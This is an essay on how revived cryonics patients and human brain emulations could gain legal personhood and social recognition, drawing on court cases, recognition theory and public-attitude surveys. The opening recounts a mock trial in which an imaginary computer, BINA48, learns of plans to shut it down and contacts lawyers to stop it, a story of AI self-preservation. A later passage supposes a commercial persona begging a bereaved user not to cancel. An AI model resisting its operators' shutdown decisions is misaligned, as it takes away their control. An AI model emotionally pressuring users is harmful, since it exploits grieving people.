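Martine Rothblatt, who founded Terasem, tried out the lawsuit in 2003 at a mock trial during an International Bar Association conference in San Francisco. She represented BINA48, an imaginary computer that a company had built to answer customers' calls. In the story, the computer read memos about a plan to switch it off and reuse its parts, and emailed lawyers for help. Rothblatt asked for an injunction to stop the company from going ahead. Audience members served as the jury and sided with the computer. The lawyer who played the judge set their verdict aside and left the question to an imaginary legislature, much as the Colorado court would do in a real case 22 years later.

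A habeas corpus petition is quick, and it needs only one sympathetic judge. Under a statute like Colorado's, the petitioner has to show that it is a person, that somebody is restraining its liberty, and that the restraint is unlawful. The revived woman in case A could do this easily if her clinic refused to let her leave. She would have to show that she was a living human being and that the clinic had no legal authority to keep her, but she would not have to prove that she was Joan.

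The emulation would struggle with each requirement. It would first have to persuade the court that "person" covers it. The firm would reply that it was keeping its own software on its own machines, just as the Colorado zoo relied on laws that let zoos keep elephants. The remedy is also a problem, because the Colorado court objected that the elephants were asking to be moved to another enclosure, not freed. An emulation always needs a computer, so a request for a different server could face the same objection. It would do better to ask for control of its own files and the right to choose who runs them.

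If a supreme court ruled against the first emulation, it would also set a precedent against later ones, and *Dred Scott* shows how hard such a precedent can be to undo. A petition therefore makes most sense when a firm is about to delete an emulation. It should include a request for a temporary injunction to protect the emulation's files until the larger question is decided.

A statute avoids most of these difficulties, because legislators can declare that an emulated human is a person without proof of consciousness and without waiting for a court to find that it always was one. They still need a majority, a workable definition, and a way to check that a claimant came from a human brain. They would also have to amend any ban on AI personhood already in force.

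The older cases suggest how to draft such a law. Virginia Minor was a person and a citizen and still could not vote, so the statute should list the rights it gives rather than rely on the word "person" to supply them. The Canadian case suggests a rule that "person" in older statutes includes recognised emulations unless the text clearly excludes them. An emulation that cannot yet speak for itself should have independent guardians, as the river does. But the next legislature can repeal a statute, perhaps before any emulation has a vote.

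A constitutional amendment would be much safer from repeal, and it could overturn a hostile Supreme Court ruling. Proposing one in the United States normally takes two-thirds of each house of Congress, and ratifying it takes three-quarters of the states, or 38 of 50. Supporters would need broad agreement that lasted for years. They would also need to address the words "born or naturalized" in the Fourteenth Amendment. If Joan was born in the United States, the woman in case A is already a citizen. The emulation was not born, so it is a citizen by birth only if it is Joan.

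Amending a state constitution is usually easier, but voters do not always approve. Alabama's voters approved protection for unborn life in 2018, while North Dakota's rejected a right to life "at any stage of development" in 2014 by nearly two to one. A state amendment also applies only within that state, and a firm can move an emulation to another state in minutes.

For case B, a statute is the best first step. Legislators should pass it before anybody runs a human emulation, because a firm could delete one before a committee had time to meet. The petition should be kept for emergencies. A constitutional amendment can wait until people have lived alongside emulations for some years, since a definition written earlier is likely to need correcting, and a constitution is the hardest place to correct it.

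## Whether people would accept them as persons

Legal rights do not guarantee social recognition, which means being treated as a person by other people and institutions in practice. If a statute made the emulation in case B a natural person, a bank clerk could still hang up on it, an employer could ignore its application, and Joan's great-grandchildren could block its calls. In *A Vital Human Need* (2009), the philosopher Heikki Ikäheimo observes that someone can hold a substantial set of rights and still be desperately excluded from everyday life with others.

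### Care, respect and esteem

The German philosopher Axel Honneth divides recognition into three attitudes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* links each to how people see themselves. People gain self-confidence from being loved, self-respect from having equal rights, and self-esteem when society values what they accomplish.

Ikäheimo's definitions of the attitudes do not depend on how the recipient feels. To respect someone is to treat her as having a say in the rules you both live by. To love her, in the broad sense that covers care, is to want her life to go well for her own sake. Ikäheimo thinks the third attitude, esteem, is close to gratitude for what someone contributes freely and out of concern for others. Valuing someone only for her usefulness doesn't count as esteem, because people value tractors in the same way.

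A slave's life lacks all three, and Ikäheimo calls it "unfree, loveless and thankless". If a firm forced Joan's emulation to keep its accounts, the emulation would be in the same position, even if the firm were pleased with the work.

A legislature can do the most about respect, because it can grant and enforce equal rights. It can also influence esteem. Honneth regards mass unemployment as a failure of recognition, since it denies people the chance to be valued for their contributions. But most theorists accept that nobody has a duty to love a particular person, so no law could require the great-grandchildren to love the emulation.

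### Alive without recognised ties

The sociologist Orlando Patterson compared 66 slaveholding societies in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982). He used "social death" for the condition of people who are alive but whose society does not recognise their ties to others. He defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natally alienated people had no recognised claim on their parents, ancestors or children, so an owner could sell an enslaved woman's son, however much she loved him.

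Social death differs from legal death. Donald Miller of Ohio was legally dead, but he had parents who talked to him. Once a court cancels her death record, the woman in case A could be legally alive but know nobody. Patterson's term "social death" fits her only loosely, since no one dominates her. It would fit the emulation much better if a firm controlled its server, gave it a product name and decided whom it could speak to.

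In *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery*, the historian Vincent Brown objects that scholars have used Patterson's abstraction as if it described how enslaved people actually lived. Brown's example is a woman who died aboard the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786. The crew forced the other captive women below deck before they had finished mourning her. The crew gave the women's ties to her no standing, but those ties led them to protest so fiercely that the captain, fearing a revolt, let several of them watch the crew lower her body into the sea.

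Brown's objection matters for emulations because a firm might report that its emulations have no family or friends and so lose nothing when it moves or separates them. An inspector should ask the emulations, because they may have formed friendships that the firm never recorded.

### Does recognition create persons?

Philosophers disagree about whether recognition responds to something that already exists or helps to bring it about. In *Primary Recognition and Secondary Recognition*, Ikäheimo names Honneth and the Finnish philosopher Arto Laitinen among those who hold the first view.

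Laitinen (2007), in *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*, argues that a being's capacities, such as self-awareness, reasoning and taking responsibility, give it its basic moral claims. The best argument for this view is that if these claims depended on recognition, the victims of a thoroughly racist society would have no claim to better treatment, and the society's refusal to recognise them could not wrong them. Likewise, the emulation in case B would lose its moral status if enough people stopped recognising it.

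Laitinen quotes Daniel Dennett for the opposite view, that treating something as a person is "to some extent constitutive of its being a person". The best argument for it is that some of a person's powers exist only between people. On the account Ikäheimo adopts, social rules are in force because people jointly accept them, and nobody can have authority over the rules on their own. If the emulation says "I refuse" and everyone who hears it logs a software fault, its refusal has no effect on what they do. Recognition also helps to build capacities, since a child who is never invited to say yes or no may never learn to do it with confidence.

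The point about capacities has little force for Joan, who had 72 years of practice, though it would matter for a damaged emulation that had to relearn how to make decisions. The point about authority is right, but it concerns what a person is able to do among others, and she can be owed that ability before she has it. Laitinen's position allows for this, since he holds that capacities ground the moral claims and actual recognition completes what he calls full personhood. His *Interpersonal recognition* also treats recognition as both a response to value and a precondition of personhood.

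An official who accepts this should never count a claimant's unpopularity as evidence that it is not a person. Popularity can't make the persona in case C a person either, although relational theories of moral status might give its popularity some weight.

### What the public thinks of digital people

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has surveyed US adults about artificial minds since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report results from three rounds with 3,500 respondents in total. Of the kinds of AI the survey covered, respondents showed the most moral concern for "exact digital copies of human brains", which averaged 3.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.63 for virtual avatars. The brain copies had scored 3.33 in the first round, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and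 Sentience (AIMS) Survey*.

The order is encouraging for case B, but the results on social connection are less so. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) also asked 1,169 adults in spring 2023 how socially connected to humans each kind of AI was. Brain copies scored significantly higher than all ten other kinds on moral concern, but on social connection they did not differ significantly from language algorithms, personal assistants or video game characters. In Ikäheimo's terms, people may be willing to care somewhat about an emulation without thinking of it as one of us.

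In 2021 about 82% of respondents also agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would deliberately hurt them, and about 58% supported a ban on developing sentience in AI. These views are compatible, since someone can oppose creating a being and still think nobody should torture it. But a broadly written ban could also stop anyone from emulating Joan.

Another team asked nearly 400 American adults to imagine digital humans whose simulated bodies and brains worked exactly like biological ones. The team told them that digital humans would have "the exact same capacities to experience suffering" as biological humans. Participants rated how bad it would be to harm one, from 0 (not at all bad) to 100 (as bad as harming a typical human). The group later assigned to discuss digital humans gave them an average of 44, while the other group gave chimpanzees an average of 84.

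The main reason seems to be that participants did not believe the description. They rated a digital human's capacity to suffer at only 54 out of 100, although the researchers had just told them it was equal to a human's. Across the study, a ten-point higher rating for a being's capacity to suffer was associated with a rating about 6.5 points higher for how bad it would be to harm it, compared with only about 1.2 points for intelligence. Opinions also varied so much that the average of 44 describes few individuals well.

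Participants then had a short conversation with a language model, GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the moral equality of either digital humans or chimpanzees. After four exchanges about digital humans, the average rating rose from 44 to 57. The researchers suspect that some participants gave the answer they thought was wanted. Even so, the result suggests that people hold their views on this subject loosely, and a firm selling a persona could shift them as easily as a campaigner for emulated people could.

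*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* found similar disbelief in five experiments with 3,455 participants, who imagined meeting future AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functionality. On average, they still attributed very low levels of consciousness to these systems. An emulation has a better claim to consciousness than most such systems because its design comes from a human brain, but the public may not recognise this difference. Specialists in a 2025 forecasting survey expected society to disagree substantially about whether digital minds exist and what they are owed, though the survey probably overrepresented people who take the subject seriously.

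### Who approves of uploading

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, studied reactions to uploading itself. Across four studies, 952 participants read about a scientist who moves his mind out of his brain, for instance into a computer, and judged what he had done. Those who knew more science fiction were more approving. Those who cared strongly about moral purity, or were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn it. Religious people were less approving in an American sample but not in a Finnish one.

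Laakasuo (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, reports that people high in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, are more likely to approve of mind uploading. This correlation doesn't show that most people who want to be uploaded are manipulative. But if the public comes to believe they are, early emulations could face suspicion about their motives as well as doubts about their minds.

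Laakasuo told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust and could not explain it. If disapproval comes partly from disgust, better evidence about consciousness may not remove it.

These studies measure whether people approve of an act, not whether they would accept the person who results from it. Many people who disapproved of sex outside marriage loved the grandchildren born from it. Others punished the children, and some legal systems denied them inheritance for centuries.

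The story also has the scientist wake up in his new form, so it assumes that he survives. Other research tests that assumption more directly. In the survey of philosophers that included the teletransporter, about 54% leaned towards calling uploading death, and 28% towards calling it survival. The philosophers Sara Weaver and John Turri found that ordinary people who read stories about duplication consistently judged that one person could be in two places at once. If that holds for emulations, the public may call two copies "Joan" more readily than philosophers would. Relatives might then accept both, but a court dividing one revival fund cannot treat them as a single claimant.

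### What answers about imaginary beings can predict

Even the choice of respondents affects the results. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the same questions to 1,099 people from a nationally representative sample and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the national sample and 57% on Prolific, and the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Differences in age, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gap, so researchers can't simply adjust for it. Many studies of attitudes to digital minds use Prolific, including the one in which people doubted that digital humans could suffer.

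The surveys are a better guide to how people rank different beings by concern than to how much they care about each. People will probably sympathise more with brain copies than with avatars at first, and the main obstacle to acceptance will probably be doubt about whether brain copies feel anything. The surveys can't show what someone will do when sympathy costs money, or when an emulation on the phone knows her grandmother's nickname. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis fear that sentient AIs could end up like farmed animals, which get little protection even though most people acknowledge that they have feelings.

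These studies also cannot show how opinion will change once people have met an emulation. Familiarity might reduce disgust, as it seems to have done with IVF. News coverage of a badly damaged emulation, or of one convicted of fraud, could increase it.

### The woman nobody is waiting for

The woman in case A should have little trouble getting respect, because strangers will see a human being. Her ten lost years should not change that. *Ten forms of recognition and misrecognition in long-term care for older people* (2018) argues that old people in care homes keep their full personhood whatever their cognitive abilities, because "they are human persons". The same principle would apply to her if the repair had left her with dementia.

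She is much more likely to go without care and esteem. Her last memories are from 2025, so she may wake up expecting to telephone her daughter Alice, and within an hour she will learn that Alice died decades ago. Her knowledge of bridges is 95 years out of date. If she also has no money, she is one of Falconer's "cryonic refugees". Countries have some experience of helping people who arrive with nothing. Since the late 1970s, Canada has let groups of private citizens sponsor refugees, usually for their first year. The sponsors find them somewhere to live, help them deal with officials and often become their first friends. A preservation contract could pay for something similar, and people revived earlier would make good sponsors.

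Supporting a revived person with public money alone could stigmatise her. The political philosopher Nancy Fraser warns that redistribution can mark those who receive it as "social parasites". A revived person would be an easy target because she chose preservation and may once have been rich. Work would help, and historians would probably pay to hear about life in 2020. But she should be free to refuse, because if others value her only as a relic, they are using her.

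### A family without a bank, or a bank without a family

The great-grandchildren might welcome the emulation in case B even if every institution turns it away. They could invite it to weddings, ask its advice and call it Joan. It would have their care and perhaps their esteem, but it could not give evidence in court, open an account or stop the firm from moving it to another server. McKenzie and colleagues mention the worry that someone who does not care about an emulated mind's interests might control the system it runs on. A loving family can do little about that without legal powers.

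In the reverse case, the courts recognise the emulation and the family does not. The great-grandchildren may think it is an expensive recording of a dead woman, or fear it will want her house back. The emulation would be safer than in the first case, because it could sue and pay for its own computing. But it remembers holding Alice when she was a baby, and Alice's descendants will not speak to it. The law should not force them to, but a mediator could at least tell them what the emulation wants, which may be only a conversation, and what it has no right to claim.

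Institutions' refusal to accept emulations as persons is the more urgent problem, because it can end in deletion and the law can correct it. An emulation rejected by its family may find its best company among other emulations, so a rule that keeps them apart for security reasons would need a strong justification.

### Affection for the persona

Bereaved people already form attachments to software that imitates the dead. In 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used a service called Project December to chat with an imitation of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years before. The service used a language model, a short description of her and samples of her messages. He knew he was talking to software but still found the conversations deeply moving. Anna Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who used chatbots, some to imitate the person they had lost and others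 as listeners or friends. The interviews show that people can find comfort in a chatbot while they grieve, but ten volunteers can't show how common such attachments are or whether they help in the long run.

If a firm had launched Joan's persona in 2036, Peter might have said good night to it every evening. His grief and love would have been real, and directed at Joan. The persona would have received the outward signs of care but, as far as anyone has reason to think, would have lacked the capacities that make care owed to it. Peter, rather than the persona, would have needed protection, for instance from a firm that raised its price each year on the anniversary of Joan's death or had the persona beg him not to cancel.

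By 2120 nobody is grieving for Joan, but her great-grandchildren could have grown up with the persona and prefer it to a confused emulation that keeps asking for Alice. A family should be free to choose which of the two it spends time with, but its preference should carry no weight when an official decides which one needs protection from deletion.

### Signs that recognition is failing

People can ignore formal rights for years, so someone has to check what happens in practice. The measures in this table adapt existing rules for humans.

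| Warning sign | What is being withheld | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and police dismiss a claimant's word because of what it is | Respect | Admit its testimony and assess its reliability case by case |
| Employers reject it, or take its work without pay or credit | Esteem | Discrimination law, test applications and wages it controls |
| Landlords turn away revived people | Respect | Fair-housing rules and a guaranteed first home |
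| Computing companies refuse to run emulations | Respect, and the means to live | A duty to serve, and a public host as a last resort |
| A host slows an emulation down or cuts off its contacts | Respect and care | A minimum speed and a right to communicate |

The right to testify comes first because the other rights depend on it. In *People v. Hall* (1854), the California Supreme Court overturned a white man's conviction for murdering a Chinese miner because Chinese witnesses had testified against him. Killing the miner was still a crime, but the ruling made it very hard to punish a white man for such a crime if the only witnesses were Chinese. Emulations need the right to testify too, since they may be the only ones to see what a firm does to other emulations on its servers. Courts would have to allow for the chance that someone had edited a witness's memory, but that is a reason to examine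 its files rather than bar its testimony.

Refusal of work is harder to prove, because an employer can always give another reason. Researchers study racial discrimination by sending out matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, and the same method would work here. Suppose 60 of 200 applications from biological humans led to an interview, but only 24 of 200 equally good ones from emulations did. That gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Some refusals would be fair, since an emulation without a robot body cannot lay bricks. But employers are more likely to hire emulations eagerly because they are cheap, and then treat them as equipment.

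An emulation needs computing as the revived woman needs housing and food. The common law has long required innkeepers to take in any traveller who can pay, if they have room, because a refusal could leave someone on the road at night. Legislators could put a similar duty on large computing companies and require them to give notice before any shutdown, so that the emulation can move its files. A public host would take emulations who cannot pay. If running one emulation at human speed cost $500 a year, an invented figure, hosting a thousand would cost $500,000 a year.

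The minimum speed matters because a host could comply with every other rule and still shut an emulation out of society by running it too slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, an emulation would need more than two hours to hear what a caller says in eight seconds, and the caller would have hung up before it could reply. Fraser argues that justice requires everyone to be able to take part in social life as an equal. For an emulation living among biological humans, that means running at roughly their speed for at least part of the day.
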